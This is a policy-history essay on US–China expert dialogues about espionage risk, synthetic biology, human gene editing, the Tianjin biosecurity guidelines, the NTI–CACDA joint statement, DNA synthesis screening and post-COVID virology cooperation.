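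Some of the others had been attending the kind of event that sustains unofficial contact. FBI agents interviewed Wu Baiyi, who headed the American studies institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, while he was in Atlanta for an event at the Carter Center. Lu Xiang, from the same academy, had spent six months at CSIS.

The State Department said that Chinese intelligence was increasingly using visiting scholars to target Americans, but would not discuss individual cases. Global Times' *‘Visa cancellations absurd’* (2019) criticised Washington for offering no evidence. Susan Shirk, who chaired a China centre at the University of California San Diego, said the United States was alienating some of its best friends in China. Michael Pillsbury, an American defence scholar, replied that China had long made Americans apply for each visit separately. Beijing had just failed to answer his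 visa application, and he wanted both countries to stop these practices.

China made contact riskier in 2023 when it revised its 2014 Counter-Espionage Law. Greitens writes that the revision widened the definition of espionage and its possible targets. Around the same time, the authorities detained employees of several foreign firms and restricted data that businesses and academics had used for research. The Ministry of State Security also opened a social media account and used its first post to call on the whole of society to help catch spies.

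Greitens reports no case against a participant in an unofficial dialogue, but a Chinese scholar now has more reason to hesitate before speaking frankly to an American. The law may even favour hosts such as CICIR, which has had official permission to meet foreigners since 1980, over independent-minded professors with no ministry to vouch for them.

### What precautions cost in candour

The hosts say very little in public about how they protect participants. The most visible precaution is the rule against quoting speakers by name. This can spare a Chinese scholar embarrassment in the press, but it doesn't stop a colleague in the same delegation from writing up the session for the ministry.

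Hypothetical cases, such as the Harvard group's scenario of an attack by a third party, also protect participants, because former officials can discuss how governments might respond without describing their own operations. But neither side then has to explain its own hacking.

Mattis warns that security services in China can get at a traveller's belongings and learn a good deal from his electronics. Yeo's handlers had the same worry about the United States, and one told him to leave his phone and notebooks behind when he flew there.

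Conversations outside the meeting room are the hardest to protect. Chinese participants talk most freely at dinners and in bars, but an intelligence officer would also use those settings to try to get information from an American. A host could reduce that risk by telling the delegation never to meet a counterpart alone, but this would prevent some of the best conversations.

Some participants, like the American whom Founders Pledge quoted, accept being reported on because they want Beijing to hear them. This works well for prepared messages but badly for half-formed ideas or doubts about one's own government's policy, both of which unofficial talks are supposed to allow.

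## What came of the science academies' meetings on synthetic biology?

American and Chinese biologists had an advantage over the analysts who argued about hacking, because they worked in the same science and wanted it to prosper. In 2011 and 2012 the American, Chinese and British national academies held three large public meetings on synthetic biology. The meetings produced no recommendations, but some of the people involved later helped write a global statement on the field. In 2015 academies from the three countries hosted a summit on human gene editing. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until strict conditions were met, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had made two such babies.

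### Three meetings in three countries

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, cells and organisms that do things not found in nature. Its practitioners treat biology as engineering, using standard parts, computer models and DNA made to order.

Custom-made DNA is also the main security worry. Drew Endy, the Stanford bioengineer who chaired the American planning committee, used smallpox to explain why at a State Department panel, transcribed in Colglazier, Endy and colleagues' *The Evolving Nature of Synthetic Biology* (2013). Governments can lock up their samples of the virus, but that protects people less if its genetic sequence is on the internet and a machine can make the DNA from it.

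The American academies and Britain's Royal Society held a meeting on synthetic biology with the OECD in 2009. They then brought in Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering and the Chinese academies of sciences and of engineering for a series of three more. Each country's academies hosted one meeting, in London in April 2011, Shanghai in October 2011 and Washington in June 2012, and about 500 people attended in all. According to the National Academies, the organisers invited China because of its growing investment in research and biotechnology. *Positioning Synthetic Biology to Meet the Challenges of the 21st Century* (Joyce, Mazza and Kendall, 2013) summarises the series.

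Research and industry took up most of the meetings. The National Academies' agenda for London lists two talks on international governance among many on laboratories, companies and investment. In Shanghai, participants spent two days on subjects such as simplified genomes and engineered yeast, and left ethics, law and patents for the last morning, according to the National Academies' *Enabling Technology for Synthetic Biology* (2011). The Washington meeting covered policy the most. Its agenda, the National Academies' *Synthetic Biology for the Next Generation* (2012), includes sessions on national strategies, responsible practice and the ownership of DNA parts.

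Serving officials took part openly. A British minister spoke in London, and Zhang Xian'en of China's Ministry of Science and Technology spoke in Shanghai and Washington. Thomas Lee, an office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, addressed the Shanghai meeting. His talk passed without incident, which is hard to imagine for a US defence official at a session on hacking.

### What the participants said about security

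Edward You, an FBI agent who worked on biological threats, made the most detailed remarks on security. According to the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges Emerging via a Networked World* (2013), he told the Washington meeting that many people in the life sciences "have never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention", the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The FBI had started talking to amateur biologists and sponsoring iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. It wanted to teach young scientists about security and to keep up with what they could do.

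Chinese speakers dealt with security more briefly. Zhao Guoping, who helped plan the Shanghai meeting, listed legal, ethical and security questions among China's future tasks, but the example Joyce and colleagues give is the fair distribution of benefits. The ethicist Qiu Renzong wanted to protect the health of people who work in the field. These concerns have little to do with someone deliberately building a pathogen.

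The three governments also had different plans for the field, as the table shows.

| Country | Plan | Public money | Regulation and public opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Roadmap with 5-, 10- and 20-year targets, the last including artificial microbial life | 260 million yuan | Legal, ethical and security questions still open; foreign partners welcome |
| Britain | Roadmap, and a council led by a minister and an industry figure | £50 million planned | Public dialogues, which advised against self-regulation |
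| United States | No overall plan | About $140 million a year | Presidential commission saw no need for new regulation yet |

The British public's advice against self-regulation looks shrewd in hindsight. So does American campaigner Jaydee Hanson's call, at the Washington meeting in June 2012, for a moratorium on using synthetic biology to change people's genetic makeup.

Joyce and colleagues made no recommendations. They wrote a factual summary and attributed every opinion to an individual speaker. Richard Johnson, a lawyer on the American planning committee, suggested that the field should draw up a global roadmap by consensus, but he was speaking for himself.

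The academies had planned to publish the summary as a joint report and to include British and Chinese representatives among its reviewers, according to the National Academies. The three reviewers thanked in the published version came from Duke University, the company Biofaction and the International Council for the Life Sciences, none of which is a Chinese institution. As with the CSIS–CICIR talks, outsiders therefore know what the Chinese participants said mainly from an account written by Americans.

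### From the symposia to a global statement

The summary reached the US State Department within weeks. William Colglazier, science adviser to the secretary of state, told the panel's audience in August 2013 that he had just finished reading it. Jonathan Margolis, the official who moderated the panel, had also chaired the session on national strategies at the Washington symposium. This is stronger evidence of reaching officials than the EastWest Institute could offer for its work on spam.

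Some of what the officials heard was about competition. Johnson told them why he thought synthetic biology mattered to American foreign policy. He called the breadth and depth of China's effort stunning and said he had learned about it partly through the six-academy project. He also warned that some countries and groups wanted to use regulation to slow American leadership. Endy asked the diplomats to prevent a return to biological weapons programmes and said it was not obvious that the United States had a biosecurity strategy. Colglazier and colleagues do not show what the State Department did in response.

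The clearest international follow-up was a statement on synthetic biology that IAP, the global network of science academies, issued on 7 May 2014. According to IAP's press release, the working group included Zhang Xian'en for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peter Leadlay for the Royal Society and Richard Murray for the US National Academy of Sciences. Zhang and Leadlay had both spoken at the symposia, and Leadlay had helped plan the London one. The group also had Japanese and European members. The statement cites the six-academy summary as earlier work.

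IAP aimed the statement largely at the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty whose advisers were due to discuss synthetic biology in Montreal that June. Environmental groups wanted a moratorium on releasing and selling synthetic organisms. IAP replied that a moratorium would be counterproductive and that existing biosafety laws were adequate if governments applied them properly. It called for clearer definitions, better training, regulation in proportion to the risk, and more public discussion.

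On deliberate misuse, IAP wrote that "the core defence rests on the responsibility of the scientific community". It wanted academies to spread codes of conduct to all researchers, including amateurs. It did not propose a way to check whether researchers followed them.

Translation made the message harder to convey. In IAP's Chinese text, the terms for biosafety and biosecurity differ by a single character. The text explains both terms once, near the beginning, so a reader who turned straight to the recommendations could easily confuse them.

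Many member academies endorsed the statement and linked to it on their websites, according to IAP's note on its reception that August. The treaty's members met in October and urged governments to be cautious about synthetic organisms, but did not impose a moratorium. IAP may have helped prevent one, though several governments with biotechnology industries had their own reasons to oppose it.

The American and Chinese academies probably agreed on this statement easily because both represent scientists, who rarely want a moratorium on their own work. They were on the same side against outside critics, much as the American and Chinese engineers had been against spammers. Gene editing was a harder test because the academies had to ask some of their own colleagues to hold back.

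### The gene-editing summit

Gene editing changes a chosen stretch of DNA in a living cell. Editing an egg, a sperm or an early embryo is called germline editing, and the change can pass to all later generations. In April 2015 a team in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The American academies were already planning a summit when the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society joined as hosts that September, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *International Summit on Human Gene Editing* (2015).

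The summit took place in Washington from 1 to 3 December 2015. The organising committee's closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research under legal and ethical oversight. The committee wrote that edited embryos "should not be used to establish a pregnancy", a line that Daley (2018) quoted to the next summit in *Genome Editing*. Al Jazeera America's *Scientists urge caution on human gene editing* (2015) reported that the committee also considered any clinical use of germline editing irresponsible "unless and until the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved" and there was "broad societal consensus". Any such use would also need proper regulatory oversight.

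The statement fell short of a ban, and fewer people had agreed to it than the headlines suggested. Only the organising committee issued it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* pointed out that the summit was not designed to produce a consensus among attendees. But the presidents of the host academies, including the Chinese one, thanked the committee and welcomed its call for them to lead a continuing discussion, according to the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015).

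### He Jiankui's announcement

On 25 November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos from which twin girls were born. He Jiankui said he had tried to make the girls resistant to HIV by disabling a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. The organisers had already put him on the summit's programme, so he almost certainly knew about the debate.

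The organising committee called the claim deeply disturbing and asked for an independent investigation. It said the experiment was irresponsible and broke international norms even if the claim was true. It cited a weak medical reason, a badly designed study, poor protection of the people involved and a lack of transparency, according to *第二届人类基因组编辑国际峰会组委会声明*, published by the Chinese science outlet 知识分子. More than 120 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter.

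The 2015 statement had failed to prevent the experiment because nobody had the job of watching for violations, and academies have no power over a researcher who keeps his work secret. The committee had also not named anyone who could decide when society had reached a broad consensus. The *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) was harsher, saying that the 2015 statement had been meant to reassure the public that scientists could regulate themselves.

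A clearer statement from the academies might not have helped much. He Jiankui ignored Chinese government guidelines that had prohibited implanting research embryos since 2003. Those guidelines carried no serious penalty, but they had more authority than anything the academies could write.

### How China changed its law

The Chinese government responded by prosecuting He Jiankui. Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that he had forged ethical review papers and deliberately avoided supervision. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. They were convicted of practising medicine illegally, because making gene-edited babies was not a specific crime in China.

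China's new civil code, which took effect in January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect the law, health and ethics. A change to the criminal law that March made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo in a person, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. China's first general biosecurity law took effect in April. The Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) finds that the country has made significant progress in legislation, but that synthetic biology and other fast-moving fields still strain its oversight system.

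The scandal probably did much more to bring about these laws than the academies' consensus. China had three years after the 2015 summit to pass them but did so only after the babies were born. The consensus was more useful for judging what had happened. Critics inside and outside China could point to a standard that predated the case, and Beijing could not easily dismiss it as foreign because the Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted the summit that produced it.

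The standard then began to shift. Some scientists had hoped that the 2018 summit would call for a global moratorium, but the organisers did not, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Instead they said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical use, as BioCentury's *Summit committee issues call to define path to clinical germline editing* (2018) reported. The pathway was to include standards for evidence, accuracy and the competence of those running trials. At the third summit, hosted by the Royal Society in London in 2023, the organisers said that heritable editing was still unacceptable for the time being.

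### Did Britain and the academies make a difference?

The 2018 summit on human genome editing is the best evidence for having more than two hosts. The Royal Society's *Statement from the organising committee of the Second International Human Genome Editing* (2018) names Hong Kong's academy, the two American academies and the Royal Society as hosts, but not the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The summit still went ahead, days after the worst scandal in the field's history. A session between CSIS and CICIR had only two hosts, so it could not have gone ahead without CICIR. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' absence was still a drawback, because Hong Kong's academy has much less standing with mainland laboratories.

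In the synthetic-biology series, Britain was the American academies' original partner and offered a third approach to dealing with the public. A Chinese official could compare his country's roadmap with a British one as well as with American practice, which made the discussion less of a contest. Still, nothing suggests that the Chinese academies would have refused to meet the Americans alone. The Johns Hopkins–Tianjin workshop went ahead during a trade war, and its report described setting standards for responsible research as a job for both countries (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2019).

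The academy setting probably mattered more than the third country. The US National Academy of Sciences has been required to advise the federal government since 1863, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a leading adviser to its government. Officials could attend a scientific meeting without seeming to negotiate. Robert Wells, who used to run the OECD's biotechnology unit, praised "leaving institutional baggage at the door", according to the National Academies.

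Awkward questions are hard to ask at a public meeting with a large audience. The summary includes no exchange in which Americans and Chinese asked about each other's military research, even though DARPA had sent a speaker to Shanghai. A small private group can at least try to ask such questions, as the Americans did with CICIR, and it can also draft a text line by line. The Tianjin guidelines combined the two approaches, since two universities worked on the text and IAP gave it a worldwide audience.

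One participant's career connects the symposia to that later work. In Shanghai in 2011, Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University gave a talk on getting bacteria to make useful chemicals from carbon dioxide. By October 2025 he was lecturing for his university's biosafety centre on the misuse of synthetic biology. His lecture included a survey of China's DNA suppliers and tools for screening their orders (Zhang 2025, *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*). He might have taken up this subject even if he had not attended a symposium.

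## What have American and Chinese biosecurity experts agreed on?

American and Chinese experts have produced two joint texts on preventing the misuse of biology. Johns Hopkins, Tianjin University and IAP finished ten voluntary guidelines for scientists in 2021. NTI and CACDA issued a joint statement in February 2026, with seven requests to the international community. The experts agree on specific measures, such as requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders, but there is little sign that either text has changed American or Chinese law.

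### The 2019 workshop

Zhang Weiwen's biosafety centre in Tianjin and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a workshop for more than 100 people in Washington on 26 July 2019. According to the Johns Hopkins center's *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (2019), the speakers included officials from the US State Department, the US health department and DARPA, as well as Lyu Xiaodong, a deputy director in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's disarmament department. With so many officials speaking, the workshop was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

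Speakers from both countries described their own rules and were fairly frank about the weaknesses. Sun Youhai, dean of Tianjin University's law school, said that China had written the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) into national law, that it had rules on dual-use technologies from 2002 and on biosafety from 2004, and that only people with a specific clearance could store pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But he thought enforcement was poor, and he acknowledged that the regulations had not prevented the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Zhang added that laboratories often carried out safety measures badly and that too few experts worked on the problem.

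On the American side, Chris Hassell of the health department explained how the government reviewed research on potential pandemic pathogens, and said that oversight had to keep pace with the science. Christopher Park of the State Department said that no single body oversaw dual-use technologies, so their risks were handled separately, and that countries shared too little information about them. Park and Lyu both thought the BWC was not enough to deal with synthetic biology.

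Two of the Americans raised harder questions. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said some experiments were too dangerous to do at all and that governments should consider which ones. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, asked whether a state has any right to know when another state is doing work that could cause a lethal pathogen to spread uncontrollably. The meeting report contains no answer to this. Within months a new coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan, and the two governments were soon arguing about what China should have told the world.

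The hosts had tentatively planned a second session in China in 2020. Their main joint work after the workshop took place online in 2021.

### How the Tianjin guidelines came about

The guidelines began as a model code of conduct for biologists written by scholars at Tianjin University. China and Pakistan submitted the code to the BWC review conference in 2016. From January 2021, the Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres worked with IAP to turn it into general principles. IAP says they did this "in close liaison with" the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry, so both governments knew about the text before the experts had finished it. None of the cyber projects has as clear a record of contact with both governments during drafting.

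On 8 April, the drafters discussed a draft online with 21 scientists and governance experts from 15 countries. The group sent written comments and met again on 26 May to agree on the text, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* (2023). IAP endorsed it in July. Wang's *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity* describes a larger process, with dozens of rounds of discussion with scientists from more than 20 countries, but that count may include earlier work on the Chinese draft.

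All this happened during the worst of the dispute over the pandemic. In April 2021 the State Department reported concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. In late August US intelligence agencies published a summary showing they disagreed on whether the virus had come from an infected animal or a laboratory incident. A week later China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented the guidelines to a BWC meeting in Geneva.

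For *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*, Bugos (2021) asked the State Department for its view. The department called IAP's endorsement "an excellent first step" towards getting scientific institutions to use the guidelines, but did not comment on China's presentation of them. American officials were apparently willing to praise the text as the work of scientists but not as a Chinese initiative. IAP's involvement helped by giving them something to welcome other than a proposal from Beijing.

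### What the guidelines ask of scientists and institutions

The definition of a scientist covers people who fund, teach, plan, publish or oversee biological research as well as those who carry it out, so an official who approves a grant has duties too.

Under the guidelines, scientists should use biology only for peaceful purposes and know and obey the relevant laws, including the ban on biological weapons. They should look for security risks at every stage of a project and weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the harm it could do. They should also protect the people and animals in their experiments, get regular ethics training, and explain their work to the public.

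Under the guidelines, institutions should prevent anyone from using their expertise, equipment or facilities to cause harm. They should also set up procedures for finding and reducing risks, and train their scientists. The guidelines encourage scientists and institutions to share good practice across borders and to offer help when a biological threat appears.

At the 2019 workshop, Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, a Macedonian diplomat who had chaired a BWC meeting, distinguished between codes that set out ideals, codes that educate and codes that can be enforced. The Tianjin text sets out ideals and can help with teaching, but it cannot be enforced. It is also very general. A virologist who discovered what makes a virus spread more easily would learn from it that she should strike a balance before publishing, but not which details to leave out or whom to consult. The drafters kept it general because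 they wanted universities, companies and governments to write their own codes from the common principles.

### The 2022 review conference

*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), a paper by China and Pakistan that Brazil co-sponsored, proposed that the BWC's ninth review conference endorse the guidelines. It also proposed that member states share their experience of spreading them and report the results to the next review conference. The prospects looked good. Many states had already spoken in favour at BWC meetings in 2021, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, and Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security staff joined a side event on the guidelines at the conference.

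The conference ended on 16 December 2022 without endorsing them. Richard Guthrie, who reported on it daily, writes in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) that endorsement had broad support but negotiators removed it to try to reach consensus. Any member state can block a BWC document, and Guthrie calls the result "consensus by deletion" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). Negotiators also removed references to gender and, as *What's Next?* (2023) from the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, notes, any mention of COVID-19.

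It is unclear who objected to the guidelines. Guthrie blames a very small proportion of delegations for the limited outcome overall, and reports that Russia rejected a different part of the document. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that the United States, or anyone else, disliked the guidelines themselves. Tianjin University has promoted them as the first international biosecurity initiative named after a Chinese city and "featuring Chinese solutions", which may have made Western delegations less willing to support them.

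Losing the reporting proposal probably mattered more than losing the endorsement, because national reports on how the guidelines had spread could have shown whether they led any laboratory or university to change its rules.

China has since promoted the guidelines in Southeast Asia. *Southeast Asian States Advance Biosafety, Biosecurity and BWC Implementation*, a report by the UN's regional disarmament centre (UNRCPD), describes a workshop in Guangzhou where Southeast Asian states discussed them. The co-chairs' summary, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), endorses the guidelines as "a practical model" and welcomes a Chinese proposal for regional cooperation on biosecurity. China is thus using guidelines that an American university helped write in its regional diplomacy.

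### The dialogue between NTI and CACDA

NTI and CACDA began their biosecurity dialogue online on 2 April 2024. More than 20 experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations took part. NTI reports that a second online round, on 14 and 15 January 2025, covered oversight of dual-use research, screening of DNA orders, AI in the life sciences and training of young specialists. The hosts met in person in Beijing in November 2025.

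NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) came out of the Beijing meeting and is dated February 2026. The two co-chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA, signed it for their organisations. They call on the international community to do seven things:

1. Make cooperation against the misuse of biology by non-state actors a shared priority.
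2. Join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those that arise where AI meets biology, and to raise safety and security standards.
3. Invest in biosecurity innovation, including technical safeguards that prevent the misuse of AI tools for biology.
4. Pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of the customers who place them, in line with each country's own laws and practices.
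5. Support experts in writing joint standards for the oversight of dual-use research, which governments could consult.
6. Develop national and international frameworks against the risks of mirror life, which nobody should ever create.
7. Keep investing in young biosecurity specialists through exchanges, workshops and joint training.

The requests about screening and mirror life are clear enough that an official could act on them. The request about young specialists would be hard to object to, but it would also be hard to tell when a government had met it.

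NTI says the dialogue will continue, but Yassif has since left her post there, so Dai will have to get to know a new American counterpart.

### What is synthesis screening?

Laboratories can order custom DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. In synthesis screening, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verifies who the customer is before filling the order. If the software finds a match, staff investigate and may refuse the order or report it to the authorities. Some laboratories now make DNA themselves with benchtop machines, so the checks also have to be built into those machines or their software.

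Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals and showed that the technology could be misused. Private organisations developed screening software for gene-synthesis companies in the mid-2000s. A voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for software and staff that their competitors can choose not to buy or hire.

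The same problem exists between countries. If only China or only the United States required suppliers to screen orders, its suppliers would be at a disadvantage and dangerous orders could go to the other country. Both countries therefore have a practical reason to want similar rules, a reason they never had with commercial hacking.

The dialogue seems to have made some progress on screening. In January 2025 the experts discussed how to spread good screening practices internationally, and about a year later the hosts asked for mandatory rules. But the phrase about domestic laws and practices lets each country decide which sequences to look for and how strict to be, so two countries could meet the request with very different systems.

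### What is mirror life?

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. Proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids. Mirror life would be an organism, most likely a bacterium, built from the opposite forms.

No such bacterium exists yet, but one could be dangerous because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. People, animals and plants might have little defence against it, and the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it escaped and found enough food, it might spread with little to stop it.

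Mirror life is a good subject for agreement because renouncing it means giving up very little today. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, and an army that released them could not protect its own population. The statement also gives a concrete answer to Relman's 2019 question about which work scientists should never do.

The 2015 gene-editing summit is a reason for caution, though. Its organisers also agreed on a limit for scientists, and He Jiankui violated it three years later. NTI and CACDA at least ask for national and international frameworks as well as restraint, but they do not say who should monitor the research or what should happen to a scientist who goes ahead with it.

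### Why the focus on non-state actors makes agreement easier

In their opening paragraph, NTI and CACDA present the danger as misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists, criminals or lone individuals, so neither government has to answer an accusation. The first CSIS–CICIR exercise and the Harvard scenario avoided accusations in the same way.

The two countries' interests are also closer on biosecurity than they were on hacking. A government can gain from stealing another country's trade secrets, but neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist releases a contagious pathogen, which would spread across borders. Each country can also carry out most of the experts' recommendations on its own. For example, each can regulate its DNA suppliers without letting the other's inspectors into its laboratories.

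However, this focus leaves out much of what the two governments fear about each other. The State Department's 2021 concerns were about military institutions. None of the seven requests is about reporting accidents at government laboratories, and Inglesby's question about a state's right to know remains unanswered.

### Has the agreement reached policy?

The United States moved closer to mandatory screening nine months after the joint statement. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, check their customers, report flagged orders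 and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The US policy on synthetic DNA screening does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president can change it. NTI is campaigning for legislation to extend screening to every supplier, and bipartisan bills are pending in both chambers of Congress. Independent scientists see the same gap. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but pointed out that it covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who joined the 2022 side event on the Tianjin guidelines, noted that it applies only inside the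 United States and to new benchtop machines.

The policy matches part of what NTI and CACDA asked for, but they are very unlikely to have caused it. President Trump had ordered tighter controls on biological research in May 2025, six months before the experts met in Beijing, and the screening policy was already 15 months overdue when it appeared. Domestic pressure was also strong. In June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

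Hopkins also thinks American rules may spread abroad without multilateral diplomacy, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. If she is right, screening could become common in China without a US–China agreement. But Chinese companies with few American customers would have little reason to comply, so talks would still be useful for reaching them.

China's requirements for its own DNA suppliers are less clear. The country's 2020 Biosecurity Law covers biotechnology research, laboratories and preparation for bioterrorism, and requires risk assessment and monitoring. The Asia Centre for Health Security describes the controls on dual-use research as a mixture of this law, export controls and older regulations. The older rules sort pathogens into four risk groups, and a list from 2006 sets the safety level at which laboratories must handle each pathogen. Because the list covers known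 pathogens, it is of limited help with organisms designed on a computer.

China's priorities may be a bigger obstacle than gaps in its rules. The Asia Centre's report rates Chinese concern about infectious diseases as high but concern about deliberate misuse as only low to moderate, citing a limited institutional response and little emphasis in national strategy. This rating is more convincing because the report's author is based in China and generally describes the system favourably. Making non-state misuse a shared priority, the first request in the joint statement, would therefore require a bigger change of emphasis from Beijing than CACDA's signature suggests.

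The United States has acted alone on dual-use research. In July 2026 the White House ended federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and for some research abroad, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy prohibits purely computational work only if an "entity of concern" is involved, but a group of US agencies will monitor how AI is used in biology. Relman might approve of a government refusing to fund experiments it considers too dangerous. But NTI and CACDA wanted experts from different countries to develop standards together, and nothing suggests that Chinese experts helped develop this policy.

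### What can a voluntary code achieve?

One objection to the Tianjin guidelines is that they are voluntary. Someone planning an attack will ignore a code of ethics, and a careless laboratory can endorse one without changing how it works.

Supporters reply that codes influence the much larger number of scientists who mean well but have never thought about misuse. In an article carried by the InterAcademy Partnership, they cite the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) commissioned in 2015 and chemistry associations later used in professional training. They attribute part of this success to the OPCW's backing, however, and biology has no comparable organisation. The BWC had a support unit of three people in 2022, and the convention's members did not endorse the Tianjin text.

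A code can also prepare the way for law. The 2014 article *Responsibilities or Requirements* argues that codes and laws are compatible, since many laws reflect norms that people already hold. *The vital importance of a web of prevention*, published in 2021, treats codes as one of several measures, alongside training and management standards. This is a reasonable defence of codes as long as the other measures exist. For example, a law is needed to make an unwilling supplier screen DNA orders, even if a code has taught scientists why screening matters.

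The guidelines are even weaker against state weapons programmes. They tell all scientists, including those in government, to observe the BWC's ban on such programmes, so a scientist under pressure to work on a weapon would have an international text to cite. But she would probably be working in secret, and refusing could end her career or worse. Neither the guidelines nor the joint statement gives anyone a way to check what military laboratories are doing, so suspicions about them are a matter for governments in the working group that the 2022 conference set up to discuss compliance and verification. UNIDIR says BWC members had largely neglected both subjects since negotiations collapsed in 2001.

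## Why did cooperation on dangerous viruses break down after COVID-19?

Cooperation between American and Chinese virologists had begun to shrink before the pandemic, but most of the breakdown followed from the dispute over where COVID-19 came from. In 2019 they were still sharing grants and visiting each other's laboratories. By early 2025 the US government had barred both the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the American non-profit that had paid for bat-virus research there from receiving federal money, and private emails between scientists in Texas and Wuhan were on the internet.

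### Cooperation after SARS

SARS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, spread from China to other countries in 2003, after the Chinese authorities responded slowly and secretively. The US government made health cooperation with China a priority. From 2004, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped China track influenza and train field epidemiologists, who go to the site of an outbreak and trace its source. In 2005, the two countries' health agencies agreed to research new infections together and to exchange experts and materials. They later worked together on bird flu and on the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

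The 2005 agreement lapsed in 2017, when the two governments could not agree on new terms. The next year China failed to hand over samples of the H7N9 bird flu virus despite repeated American requests, although it had shared such samples before.

The United States was also reducing its presence in China. The CDC's staff there fell from about 47 to about 14 after January 2017, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. Linda Quick, who worked inside China's disease-control agency, was among those who left. She did so after learning that her post would end in September 2019, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020).

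The trade war was one reason for the cuts. Another was that China needed less help, partly because the earlier programmes had worked. Nobody can know whether Quick would have heard about the first cases in Wuhan sooner than Washington did, but she had been training the kind of people China sent to investigate them.

### The academies' laboratory-safety series

The main unofficial channel was the National Academies' laboratory-safety series, which began in 2015. According to the National Academies, the American side included directors of BSL-4 laboratories, virologists, immunologists, former CDC officials and retired military specialists in biodefence. They and their Chinese counterparts discussed how to run and secure high-containment laboratories, share research data, and use gene editing responsibly in infectious-disease research. The organisers also hoped to start joint research and training.

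*U.S. China Dialogue on the Challenges of Emerging Infections* (2019), the National Academy of Sciences' draft plan for a later meeting, reports that participants had met in the United States in January 2018 and later in Harbin, where they concentrated on gene editing in pathogen research. At the Harbin meeting, the director of China's disease-control centre and the heads of the institutes that ran China's three BSL-4 laboratories also backed the idea of a laboratory network. The organisers wanted to meet next in Kunming in October or November 2019 and focus especially on rapid vaccine development and research with monkeys in high containment. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

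The series had therefore reached the right people. The director of the disease-control centre ran the agency responsible for detecting new epidemics, and the laboratory heads would be the first to know about an accident.

### The agreement between Galveston and Wuhan

One result of the series, according to the draft plan, was a partnership between the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas, directed by James Le Duc, and the BSL-4 laboratory in Wuhan, directed by Yuan Zhiming. Galveston trained two young Chinese researchers in BSL-4 work, and they returned to work in Wuhan, according to TheBlaze's *Records show top U.S. biosafety expert urged counterparts in Wuhan*. In October 2018, Le Duc and Yuan published an editorial in *Science* about a network for safe and secure laboratories.

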